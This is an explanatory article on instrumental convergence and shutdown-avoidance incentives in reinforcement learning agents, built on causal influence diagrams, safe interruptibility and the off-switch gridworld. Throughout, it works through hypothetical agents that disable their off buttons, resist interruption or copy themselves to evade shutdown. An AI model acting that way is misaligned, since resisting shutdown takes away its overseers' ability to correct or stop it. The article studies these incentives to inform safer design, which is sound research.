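# Power-seeking and self-preservation as instrumental incentives in reinforcement learning agents: what formal causal models show

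## The claim and the models used to test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence argue that a sufficiently capable system will tend to avoid shutdown and gain power whatever its designers built it to do, because a system that lacks power or has been switched off achieves very little. The argument was first made in prose, but since the mid-2010s researchers have put parts of it into mathematics, mainly using causal diagrams and Markov decision processes. The latter are the standard model of an agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards.

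### Omohundro's chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. His standard example is a chess-playing robot. In the version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot has a utility function, which is a rule that scores every possible outcome with a number. The score rises with each game the robot wins against a good player. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so futures in which it is unplugged score low. A system that picks the action with the highest expected score will therefore act to prevent the unplugging, even though its goal doesn't mention survival. The robot also has a reason to acquire resources, because more computing power improves its play and money buys chess books and tutors. In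 *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) condensed the self-protection argument into a single conditional sentence about chess and being turned off.

Much of the argument depends on how little this goal contains. Omohundro points out that the chess utility function puts no negative weight on murder, which is why his robot would kill to stay plugged in. He also defines drives as tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted", so he is describing a default that a richer goal could override.

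The argument also assumes that the system maximises expected utility. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture, Omohundro (2009) defends this assumption with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. Any agent that does not act as if it maximises expected utility is open to losses of this kind. He thinks a machine that can rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, and would end up close to the textbook rational agent.

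### Bostrom's thesis and the gap in it

The name "instrumental convergence" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom argues that attaining some instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those values.

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has a reason to preserve itself, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because in many scenarios it can make success more likely if it is still around. He hedges this more than people who cite him usually do, saying that the reason holds "under a fairly wide range of conditions" and "to some degree". It is also weaker for software than for people. A program that can copy itself exactly need not care about any particular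 body or installation, and Bostrom considers preserving an agent's goals more fundamental than preserving the agent. An agent that expected a faithful replacement to carry on its work would therefore lose little by being shut down.

He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, he says, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so. He sees less pressure towards perfect rationality than Omohundro does, because an agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker who could exploit incoherence in its probabilities has no strong reason to remove all of it.

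Bostrom's sentence contains two claims joined by the word "implying", which the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as survival, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Many later writers state only Goal Realization and then assume or argue for the step to Goal Pursuit. Thorstad thinks this step is the difficult one, because agents have several goals at once and are not always willing to sacrifice the rest for one. He writes that money would help him with many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Goal Pursuit also leaves open how far an agent would go, since an agent could want a salary without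 wanting control of the world.

The chess robot has no such gap, because it has only one goal and does whatever helps achieve it. The objection therefore applies to how far Omohundro's example generalises, not to the example itself. Finding out how far it generalises requires models in which the goal, the situation and the quality of the agent's decisions can vary separately.

### A robot with an off button

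In a simple example, a robot carries parcels across a warehouse. It has an off button, which a supervisor sometimes presses. The robot can spend a minute attaching a cover over the button, after which nobody can press it.

In reinforcement learning a *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, an *action* is something the agent can do there, and a *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Here is the robot's, with one step per minute:

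| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, button exposed | Carry a parcel | 1 | Exposed with probability 0.9, off with probability 0.1 |
| On, button exposed | Fit the cover | 0 | On, button covered |
| On, button covered | Carry a parcel | 1 | On, button covered |
| Off | None | 0 | Off |

A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does given what it observes. An *optimal policy* is one that maximises expected total reward. Over an unlimited future that total could be infinite, so researchers usually shrink later rewards using a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γⁿ, so an agent with a low γ gives little weight to distant rewards.

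The robot has a choice only while its button is exposed. If it always carries parcels in that state, its expected discounted total V satisfies V = 1 + 0.9γV, because it collects one parcel now and has a 90 per cent chance of being in the same state a minute later. That gives V = 1/(1 − 0.9γ). If it fits the cover first, it earns nothing for one minute and then one parcel a minute for ever, for a total of γ/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.5, carrying is worth about 1.8 and covering 1, so the optimal policy leaves the button alone. The optimal policy disables the button once γ exceeds roughly 0.76. At γ = 0.9, for example, carrying is worth about 5.3 and covering 9.

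This example reproduces Omohundro's reasoning without assuming any drive or including survival in the rewards. But the result depends on the rewards and the discount factor. If the robot is rewarded only for each minute it spends switched off, the optimal policy never touches the cover, and if the reward is the same in every state, all policies are equally good. Bostrom's requirement that the goal extend into the future corresponds to a condition on the discount factor.

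### Causal diagrams

Solving an MDP gives its optimal policy but does not by itself show why one action is better than another. Fitting the cover might increase the robot's reward because it keeps the robot running or because of some by-product of the fitting. Distinguishing these reasons requires tracing the action's effect along particular paths, which causal models do.

A causal graph joins variables with arrows that run from cause to effect and never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the stock example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which leads the security company to call. If someone triggers the alarm by hand, the company may call, but no burglar appears, because changing a variable from outside affects only the variables downstream of it.

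A *structural causal model* makes this exact with two kinds of variables. Exogenous variables represent everything the model leaves unexplained and contain all the randomness. Each endogenous variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and its own exogenous variable. An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in a particular case if some variable had been different. To compute it, we keep the exogenous variables at their values from that case, make the intervention, and recompute the endogenous variables.

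*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds an agent to a causal graph by sorting the graph's variables into three kinds: decisions, which the agent makes; utilities, whose sum it tries to maximise; and chance variables, which are the rest. The resulting graph is called a *causal influence diagram*, and its arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it decides. The diagram gives only the structure. A *structural causal influence model* adds the functions and probabilities for every variable except the decisions. When the agent picks a policy, the policy supplies the missing functions, and the model becomes an ordinary structural causal model that can be used to analyse interventions and counterfactuals.

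For the parcel robot, shrink the shift to a single choice followed by a long remainder. The diagram has five nodes:

- *Choice*, a decision: carry a parcel in the first minute, or fit the cover.
- *Press*, a chance node: whether the supervisor reaches for the button at the end of that minute, with probability 0.1.
- *Running*, a chance node with arrows from Choice and Press. The robot is off if it carried and the supervisor reached for the button, and on otherwise.
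- *First minute*, a utility node with an arrow from Choice: 1 parcel for carrying, 0 for covering.
- *Rest of shift*, a utility node with an arrow from Running: 20 parcels if the robot is on, 0 if it is off.

No arrow enters Choice, because the robot cannot see the supervisor coming. Carrying gives 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19 parcels on average and covering gives 20, so covering is the optimal policy.

Suppose that on one shift the robot carried, the supervisor pressed the button, and the robot delivered one parcel. An ordinary counterfactual is that if the robot had fitted the cover and the supervisor had still reached for the button, it would have delivered 20. A nested counterfactual changes only one route. The robot fits the cover, at the usual cost of one parcel, but Running takes the value it would have had if the robot had carried. The expected total is then 18 instead of 20, so covering gains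 two parcels through Running alone. Everitt and Carey's group use nested counterfactuals like this to define an instrumental control incentive, which formalizes the idea that an agent has a use for influencing some variable.

### Why correlations are not enough

Statistics from many shifts are not enough to identify the robot's incentives, because a variable can predict deliveries without affecting them. Suppose a lamp on the robot glows whenever it is running. The lamp predicts deliveries as well as Running does, but keeping it lit with a spare battery delivers no parcels. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in their 2019 paper, about a program that recommends a calorie intake. The program could learn something about a user's exercise from the dirty gym clothes in the laundry basket. Observing the clothes is therefore useful, but controlling them is not, because dirtying them by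 other means would not make the user fitter.

In that case a careful statistician would probably guess the truth. In other cases, no amount of data on the agent's behaviour would help. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams of one situation in which a variable X really does affect the utility. Only one diagram has an arrow from X to the utility, but both give the same joint distribution over all variables under every policy the agent could adopt. Only the diagram with the arrow correctly shows whether the agent has a use for controlling X.

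The same thing can happen with the robot. If the supervisor reaches for the button on every shift, Choice alone determines whether the robot keeps running. Someone could then replace the arrow from Running to Rest of shift with one from Choice to Rest of shift. The new diagram would fit the records of every shift under every policy, but according to it, staying on would be useless to the robot. Telling the two diagrams apart requires intervening on Running itself, for instance by restarting a robot that the supervisor has just switched off and seeing whether parcels arrive.

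Older work on influence diagrams allowed diagrams like the faulty one, as long as everything the decision affected was downstream of it. Everitt and Carey's group requires every arrow to be causal, so the modeller must know the causal structure beforehand. They argue that this structure often follows from the designers' own choices about the agent and its objective. That seems right for a recommender system with a known reward, but more doubtful for an agent acting on the open internet.

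### Three questions

We can use these tools to split the claim that capable agents avoid shutdown into three questions. Much confusion comes from using evidence about one of them to answer another.

*Can the incentive exist?* The parcel robot example answers this for one set of numbers. Causal diagrams can answer it for whole families of set-ups, because if a diagram's structure rules out an incentive, no choice of numbers can create it. But Everitt and colleagues warn in their 2019 paper that a diagram can overstate incentives, since an incentive it permits may be absent for some choices of probabilities. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, or whether the robot gains by staying on or by being off, since a robot rewarded for being off also has a reason to influence Running.

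The claim covers "a wide range of final goals", so testing it means finding out whether the incentive exists for most goals. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a philosophical paper in draft, frames this as a question about what we should expect from Sia, a superintelligent agent about whose desires we know nothing. Answering it requires a way of counting or weighing goals and a proof about the share of them that favours staying on. An example or a diagram drawn for one objective is not enough. The evidence consists of theorems about reward functions in MDPs and results in decision theory about arbitrary desires. Its strength depends on whether the way of counting is related to the goals that real systems end up with.

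*Does a trained agent act on the incentive?* Optimal policies are a mathematical ideal. Everitt and Ortega's group call the assumption of perfect rationality almost always unrealistic, but defend it as the limit that increasingly intelligent agents approach. Training produces a policy that did well enough in the situations the agent met. An agent that never came across the cover may never fit it, even where fitting it would be optimal, and a badly trained agent may fit it where that means delivering fewer parcels. Thorstad's Goal Pursuit at least partly concerns this question, and the relevant evidence comes from theorems about training and experiments on actual systems. Experiments show what one system did in one set-up, but usually don't establish why.

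### What hangs on the answers

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating its overseers. Designers can largely achieve it by avoiding the goals that staying on helps with, if those goals are few and odd. If staying on helps with most goals, even an agent with a harmless-looking objective may resist shutdown, so designers have to build corrigibility in deliberately and check that it survives training. The concern also applies to software. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on the same puzzle addressed to decision theorists, mentions digital agents that resist shutdown by copying themselves to new servers.

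An agent with an incentive to respond to its shutdown button will not necessarily obey it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that designers may want a system to have this incentive so that it stops when asked. But suppose the parcel robot has a camera, which adds an arrow from Press to Choice, and nothing else changes. The optimal policy is then to fit the cover when the supervisor reaches for the button and to carry a parcel otherwise.

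## What a causal diagram shows about an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown

*Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, defines an instrumental control incentive using the kind of calculation that showed the parcel robot's cover gains two parcels through Running alone.

A supervisor presses an agent's shutdown button with probability 0.5. The agent's only decision, made beforehand, is whether to disable the button. The agent gets a reward of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it is shut down, and disabling the button reduces its reward by 1. If it disables the button, it gets 9. If it leaves the button alone, it gets 10 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 5. The optimal policy is therefore to disable the button.

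The diagram has a decision node, *Disable*, and a chance node, *Press*. Both have arrows into another chance node, *Shutdown*, which determines a utility node, *Pay*. A second utility node, *Cost*, depends only on Disable. The agent decides before it knows whether the supervisor will press the button, so no arrow enters Disable.

### Value of control

Since the 1980s, decision analysts have asked what it would be worth to a decision-maker to set some variable directly. A variable has positive *value of control* if the agent could expect more utility by choosing a new rule for that variable along with its policy. In symbols, the condition is

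max over π of E[U] < max over π and g of E[U under g]

where U is total utility, π ranges over the agent's policies and g ranges over replacement rules for the variable. A replacement rule may use only the variable's existing direct causes, so the agent gets control of the variable but no new information.

Shutdown has positive value of control, because an agent that could set it to "no" directly would avoid the penalty for disabling the button and get 10 instead of 9. Press also has positive value of control, because an agent that could stop the supervisor from pressing the button would get 10 too. The agent in the diagram can't do that, because no arrow runs from Disable to Press.

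This is why Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that value of control overstates an agent's incentives. A chess program would always gain from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if it had no way to make that happen. They made the same criticism of value of information, which is what an agent would gain by observing a variable before it decides. A pilot would gain from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were broken beyond repair. Neither fact helps much in predicting what the program or the pilot will do.

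A simple rule identifies the variables that can have value of control. Once we delete the arrows into the decision from any observation that cannot help the agent choose, there must still be a directed path, one that follows the arrows, from the variable to a utility node. The path may run through the decision. Everitt and colleagues (2019) give the example of a program that uses a fitness tracker to recommend a calorie intake. They point out that better tracker firmware would be valuable because it would make the step count more accurate and so improve the recommendation. A better estimate of walking distance would have no value if the tracker computes it from the step count, which the program already sees.

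For some reward values, value of control can also be zero when the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown. Suppose disabling the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The agent disables it and gets 10, the most it could get. Direct control of Shutdown would therefore add nothing, even though the agent's reward depends on the control it already has through the button.

Value of control is still useful for deciding which of a diagram's assumptions to check. If the agent cannot affect a variable, then according to the diagram it makes no difference that the agent would benefit from controlling it. But diagrams are usually approximations, and Everitt and colleagues worry that agents will find routes the designers left out. Their example is the video game *Super Mario*, where someone showed that the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle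 use to rewrite its own reward. In the button example, the missing arrow from Disable to Press represents the assumption that the agent cannot talk the supervisor out of pressing the button. The value of control on Press is a reason to check that assumption.

### The instrumental control incentive

To predict what an agent will do, we need to know what it gains by influencing a variable through the decision it actually has. Comparing 9 with 5 doesn't show this, because the difference also includes the penalty for disabling the button.

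A nested counterfactual, like the one for the parcel robot, separates the two effects. The optimal policy disables the button. If the supervisor then presses it, the agent stays on and ends up with 9. If the agent had left the button alone, it would have been off. The nested counterfactual puts that "off" into the original case and changes nothing else. The agent still loses 1 for disabling the button but earns nothing, so its total is −1. If the supervisor doesn't press the button, the agent stays on whether or not it disabled the button, so its total is still 9. The average over both cases is 4.

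The value 4 comes from a hybrid situation in which Shutdown takes the value it would have if the agent had left the button alone, but the agent still incurs the penalty for disabling it. No available decision produces this situation. The difference between 9 and 4 is the effect of the decision through Shutdown alone. This is a natural indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis, which studies how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable.

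For the general definition, write X(d) for the value a variable X would have taken if the agent had chosen d, and U(X(d)) for the total utility when X takes that value and everything else stays as it was. Let o stand for what the agent observes before deciding. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy,

E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

for some decision d. Carey and colleagues spell out that d is an alternative decision and that o must be something the agent has a non-zero chance of observing. In the button example the agent observes nothing, d is leaving the button alone, and the two sides are 4 and 9.

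Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive reading in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that has all the other effects. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility. In the button example, the first copy determines whether the button works, and the second determines whether the agent pays.

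### The criterion for diagrams

Computing the incentive requires every function and probability in the model, and designers rarely have all of them, so Everitt and colleagues looked for a test that uses only the diagram. A diagram *admits* an incentive if at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits its arrows produces the incentive. They proved that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. The button diagram has such a path from Disable through Shutdown to Pay. It has no such path through Press, so the agent cannot have an instrumental control incentive on whether the supervisor presses the button.

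The theorem has two halves. *Soundness* means that the test never wrongly rules out an incentive. If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, either the decision has no path to X or X has no path to any utility. If the decision has no path to X, X(d) equals X for every d, so replacing X with X(d) changes nothing. If X has no path to any utility, changing X changes no utility. Either way, the two expected utilities are equal for every policy, including the optimal ones.

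*Completeness* means that whenever the path exists, some model that fits the diagram contains the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove this by constructing such a model. Every variable on the path takes the value 0 or 1 and copies the variable before it, and everything off the path is always 0. The utility at the end of the path therefore equals the decision. The only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1, but if X behaved as though the agent had chosen 0, the utility would be 0.

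The constructed model needn't resemble the system the diagram describes. Completeness means that no test using only the arrows could rule out more incentives, but it doesn't show how common the incentive is among models that fit the diagram.

Designers can use the criterion by breaking either half of the path. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that chooses posts for a social media user and earns reward for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift opinions, for example by stirring up emotions that make the user more predictable. The designers can't easily stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can base the reward on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path from the changed opinions to the reward.

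A design called a counterfactual oracle breaks one half of the path at a time. It addresses the worry that a question-answering system's answers can come true because people believe them. For example, if a respected system predicts a company's bankruptcy, investors may panic and cause it. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the operators toss a coin for each question. On heads, they read the answer but give no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the operators reward the system for being right once the truth is known. The system is therefore never rewarded for an answer that could have affected the world.

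### The button with other payments

An agent can meet the criterion for an instrumental control incentive on Shutdown and still do nothing to avoid being shut down. In the button example, suppose the penalty for disabling the button rises from 1 to 6 while the diagram stays the same. Disabling now yields 4 and leaving the button alone yields 5, so the optimal policy leaves it alone. To test for the incentive, we let Shutdown behave as if the agent had disabled the button, while the agent still leaves it alone. The agent then always runs and incurs no penalty, for a total of 10. Since 10 differs from 5, the agent still has the incentive.

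If the agent instead gets 10 for being off as well as for running, it leaves the button alone and gets 10 whether or not the supervisor presses it. Changing Shutdown doesn't affect its pay, so the incentive is gone, although the diagram still has an arrow from Shutdown to Pay. A modeller who knew the payments might delete the arrow, but a diagram drawn before the payments were set would include it and would not show that they were equal. Some proposals for safe shutdown use compensating payments of this kind.

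In the final case, the agent receives a reward of 12 for being off. Leaving the button alone then yields 11 on average. If Shutdown instead behaved as if the agent had disabled the button, the agent would always run and receive only 10. Because these two values differ, the agent again has an incentive to control Shutdown, but now it gains from being shut down. It would press the button itself if it could do so without losing any reward.

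| Cost of disabling | Pay when off | Value of disabling | Value of leaving alone | Optimal policy | Value if only Shutdown changes | Incentive on Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 5 | Disable | 4 | Towards staying on |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 5 | Leave alone | 10 | Towards staying on |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Leave alone | 10 | None |
| 6 | 12 | 4 | 11 | Leave alone | 10 | Towards being off |

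The same formula covers all four rows. Let p be the probability that the button is pressed, r the reward for running, s the reward for being off, and c the penalty for disabling the button. Disabling the button gives an expected reward of r − c, and leaving it alone gives (1 − p)r + ps. The effect of disabling through Shutdown alone is p(r − s). If this is positive, the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, and if it is negative, the agent has an incentive to be shut down. If it is zero, there is no incentive either way. The agent disables the button when p(r − s) is greater than c.

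An instrumental control incentive on shutdown is a much weaker condition than its name suggests. In this example, it exists for almost any values of r and s, and is absent only if r equals s or the supervisor never presses the button. A path in the diagram therefore gives little support to the claim that agents avoid shutdown. To support that claim, we need to know whether r is usually larger than s, and how the difference compares with the reward the agent would lose by resisting.

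The direction also matters to anyone who inspects behaviour, because the agent leaves the button alone in each of the last three rows, but for different reasons. If disabling the button took little effort, then of the three, only the agent in the second row would start to do it.

### Incentives that depend on the agent's other options

The definition evaluates the incentive under the optimal policy, so giving the agent another option can remove the incentive. With the original payments, disabling the button costs 1. Now the agent can also hire an identical machine to finish its work if it is turned off, which adds "hire a backup" to the decision and an arrow from the decision to Pay. If the backup costs 0.5, hiring it is worth 9.5 and is the best choice. The agent then gets the same pay whether it is on or off, so it has no incentive on Shutdown. This is a version of Bostrom's point that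 a program with a faithful replacement has less reason to preserve itself. If the backup costs 2, disabling the button is the best choice again, and the incentive returns. If both options cost 1, both are optimal, and there is no incentive because the definition requires the effect under every optimal policy.

An agent can also disable its shutdown button without having any incentive on shutdown. Everitt and colleagues note that their definition ignores side effects, so every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way without there being an incentive on it. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 10 whether it is running or off, but the easiest route for a new cable goes through the button's housing, so cutting the button out raises the reward to 11. The agent cuts it out and gets 11 whether it is then on or off, but its supervisor can no longer shut it down. An incentive analysis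 would correctly find no incentive on shutdown, but that finding could falsely reassure readers that the supervisor could still shut the agent down.

An incentive on one variable can also lead to the same decisions as an incentive on another. In the social media example, Carey and colleagues point out that the redesign fails if the click predictions already include the effect of changed opinions, because the system would then be rewarded for changing them. They suggest training the prediction model by showing each user only one post. The same problem can arise with shutdown. Suppose a shutdown button cuts the power to both an agent and its data recorder, and the agent's reward depends only on whether the recording is complete. The agent may disable the button to protect the recorder, even though no path runs from the agent's being off to its reward.

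### Responding to the button

Designers usually want an agent to notice when its shutdown button is pressed and stop. The corresponding concept is a *response incentive*. A policy responds to a variable if setting that variable from outside would change the agent's decision in at least one case. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The agent settles on its policy before the variable is set, so the change can affect its decision but not its rule for deciding.

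Suppose for now that the button only lights a lamp and doesn't cut the power. The agent sees the lamp and chooses whether to stop. Its reward is 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it stops, whether or not the lamp is lit. The optimal policy ignores the lamp, because once the agent has chosen, the lamp carries no information about its reward. Everitt and colleagues call such an observation nonrequisite. By their criterion, a diagram admits a response incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path from the variable to the decision remains after we delete the arrows from nonrequisite observations. Here no path remains, so no reward function that fits this diagram could make every optimal policy respond to the lamp.

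The lamp creates the incentive only if it gives the agent useful information. Suppose a hazard arises half of the time, running during a hazard gives a reward of −20, and the supervisor presses the button exactly when there is a hazard. Under every optimal policy, the agent then runs when the lamp is dark and stops when it is lit, for an average reward of 5. Without the lamp, the agent's best choice would be never to run, for a reward of 0. The hazard has a response incentive too, because the agent responds to it through the lamp without observing it directly.

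Because the policy is already settled, this agent would also stop if someone lit the lamp as a test. But the optimal policy depends on how often a lit lamp signals a hazard. If a fraction q of lit lamps are tests with no hazard, running when the lamp is lit is worth 30q − 20 on average. If q is above 2/3, the optimal policy for an agent trained in those conditions is to ignore the lamp and keep running.

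A response incentive can be harmful when the button really cuts the power, as it was for the parcel robot with a camera. In the earlier version where being off gives a reward of 0 and disabling the button subtracts 6, the agent left the button alone. If that agent can see the supervisor's hand in time to react, it disables the button whenever the supervisor is about to press it, which raises its average reward from 5 to 7. Without seeing the supervisor, the agent would disable the button only if the penalty for doing so were less than 5. When it can see the supervisor, it will accept any penalty up to 10, because it disables the button only when a press is coming.

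The criterion treats the lamp that made the agent stop and the hand that made it resist the same way, because both are useful observations with a path to the decision. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram shows only whether the agent has an incentive to respond. They leave to future work the question of when agents respond appropriately, which is most of the problem for shutdown.

In other applications, designers want to remove response incentives. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades with a predictor that takes each applicant's high school as an input. In this hypothetical example, race affects which school a student attends, and the quality of the school affects later grades. The predictor can then have a response incentive on race even though race is not an input, and the designers can remove the incentive by withholding the school.

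### Changing environments and several decisions

The method doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and it requires a known causal graph. It is also poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, an agent that built itself a second power supply would add a causal path that the original diagram may not contain.

The theorems also cover only a single decision, but the choice of a whole policy in a Markov decision process can count as one. For the parcel robot, we would draw one node for its policy, with arrows to what happens in each minute. Everitt and colleagues later describe this as one of two ways to handle an agent that acts repeatedly. It works only if there is a single agent, and it hides which of the agent's choices an incentive belongs to. We might learn that the robot gains by staying on in the afternoon, but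 not whether that gives it a reason to fit the cover at nine or at noon.

The other way is to pick one decision and hold all the others fixed, which can include the decisions of other agents. But those agents may react to the decision we picked. A supervisor who learns that the robot has covered its button may switch off the power at the wall. If we hold the supervisor's behaviour fixed, we will overestimate how useful the cover is. Other agents' reactions can also make information harmful. Extra information never hurts a lone agent, but it can hurt one whose opponent knows about it and acts more cautiously as a result.

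Everitt and colleagues report a complete criterion for the value of information when a single agent makes several decisions and remembers enough about the earlier ones, and a way to model agents that forget. They leave general definitions and criteria for control incentives with several decisions and several agents to future work. Until those exist, they suggest using the single-decision test only if no other part of the system would adapt to the hypothetical change in the test.

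Many reinforcement learning systems fail that condition. In an *actor-critic* system, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor's objective is a high score, and the critic's is to predict the reward that follows. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the action affects the state of the world and the reward, but no arrow leads from the state to the actor's score, because the critic scores the action without observing the outcome. By the single-decision test, the actor therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the state. It still behaves as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. If disabling a shutdown button led to more reward in training, the critic would come to score that action highly and the actor would choose it, even though the diagram has no path from the action through shutdown to the actor's objective.

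## How the learning algorithm affects resistance to interruption and goal change

The critic in an actor-critic system learns from everything that happens in training, including when a person stops the agent. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Its designers want it to go outside, but it rains half of the time, and when it rains someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. The robot loses some reward each time this happens, so it may learn to stay inside and sort boxes instead. A robot could learn to disable its off button in the same way.

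Deleting the interrupted shifts from the training data doesn't reliably fix this, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce a bias of its own. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) considers switching off learning whenever someone presses the button. If the press ends the trial, though, the agent still collects less reward than it would have otherwise. The paper instead proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep working and earning reward. This presumably works only while the agent can't tell the simulation from the warehouse.

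### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. Their scheme has a rule for when to interrupt, a replacement policy such as "stop moving", and a probability θ that the interruption takes effect when someone presses the button. During an interruption, the replacement policy picks the actions, but the learning algorithm treats them as if the agent had chosen them.

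Interruptions take effect only with probability θ because an agent that people always stop at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. The button therefore has to fail occasionally during training, although θ rises towards 1 over time. A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for any interruption rule and replacement policy, some such schedule for θ still lets the agent learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

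That is usually not the behaviour that earns the most reward. In a two-state example from Orseau and Armstrong, one action gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is. Another gives 1 and leads to a second state, where the agent can earn 1 again unless an interruption forces it to take an action that gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, going to the second state is worth 2 without interruptions, and staying in the first is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect in the second state at least half of the time, going there is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will then stay in the first state and never reach the one where people interrupt it.

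Whether an agent learns to do this depends on its update rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which predicts the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. Suppose the agent takes an action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. Each algorithm then moves its estimate for that action towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
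- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

If an interruption imposes a poor next action, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the step that led there. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the best action will follow, even when the agent takes a different one. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update during an interruption using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the imposed one.

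These proofs require a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other and never stops trying every action. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent, which no computer could run, that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. The result shows that an extremely capable learner need not resist. But it doesn't refute Omohundro's argument, which is about agents that maximise what they expect to get, because this agent plans as if it will never be interrupted.

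That also makes it a poor model for planned stops. If a robot shuts down at two every morning, its owners want it to put down whatever it is carrying shortly before then. Orseau and Armstrong say that such cases may need a completely different solution. They also assume that the designers have already written the correct reward function. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended their definition to several agents that learn side by side.

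### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a test of safe interruptibility among its environments, which are grids of at most ten by ten cells. In this off-switch environment, a robot has to cross a warehouse through a narrow corridor. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of stopping the robot until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. The robot receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step. It can disable the interruption by pressing a button away from the direct route.

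The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour past the button takes 12, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the environment. The detour therefore always earns 38. The direct route earns 42 if the robot isn't interrupted and −100 if it is, for an average of −29, so an agent that maximises reward will press the button. Leike and colleagues judge the agent by a hidden score that counts only uninterrupted episodes, which gives the direct route 42 and the detour 38. They acknowledge that this score only approximates safe interruptibility and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

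Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks instead of tables: Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, and A2C, an actor-critic method. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but neither did well on the hidden scores in the group of environments that includes the off switch. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm was designed to do well on those scores.

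### Modified-action Markov decision processes

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the MDP to cover cases where a supervisor replaces the agent's action with another. In an ordinary MDP, the action that occurs is always the one the policy selects. A modeller can sometimes represent the supervisor through the transition probabilities, by treating "carry" as "try to carry" and having the attempt sometimes fail. But this makes the supervisor part of the task, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to avoid. It is also impossible if the supervisor looks at the whole policy, for example by checking what the agent would do in another state, because transition probabilities in an MDP depend only on the current state and action.

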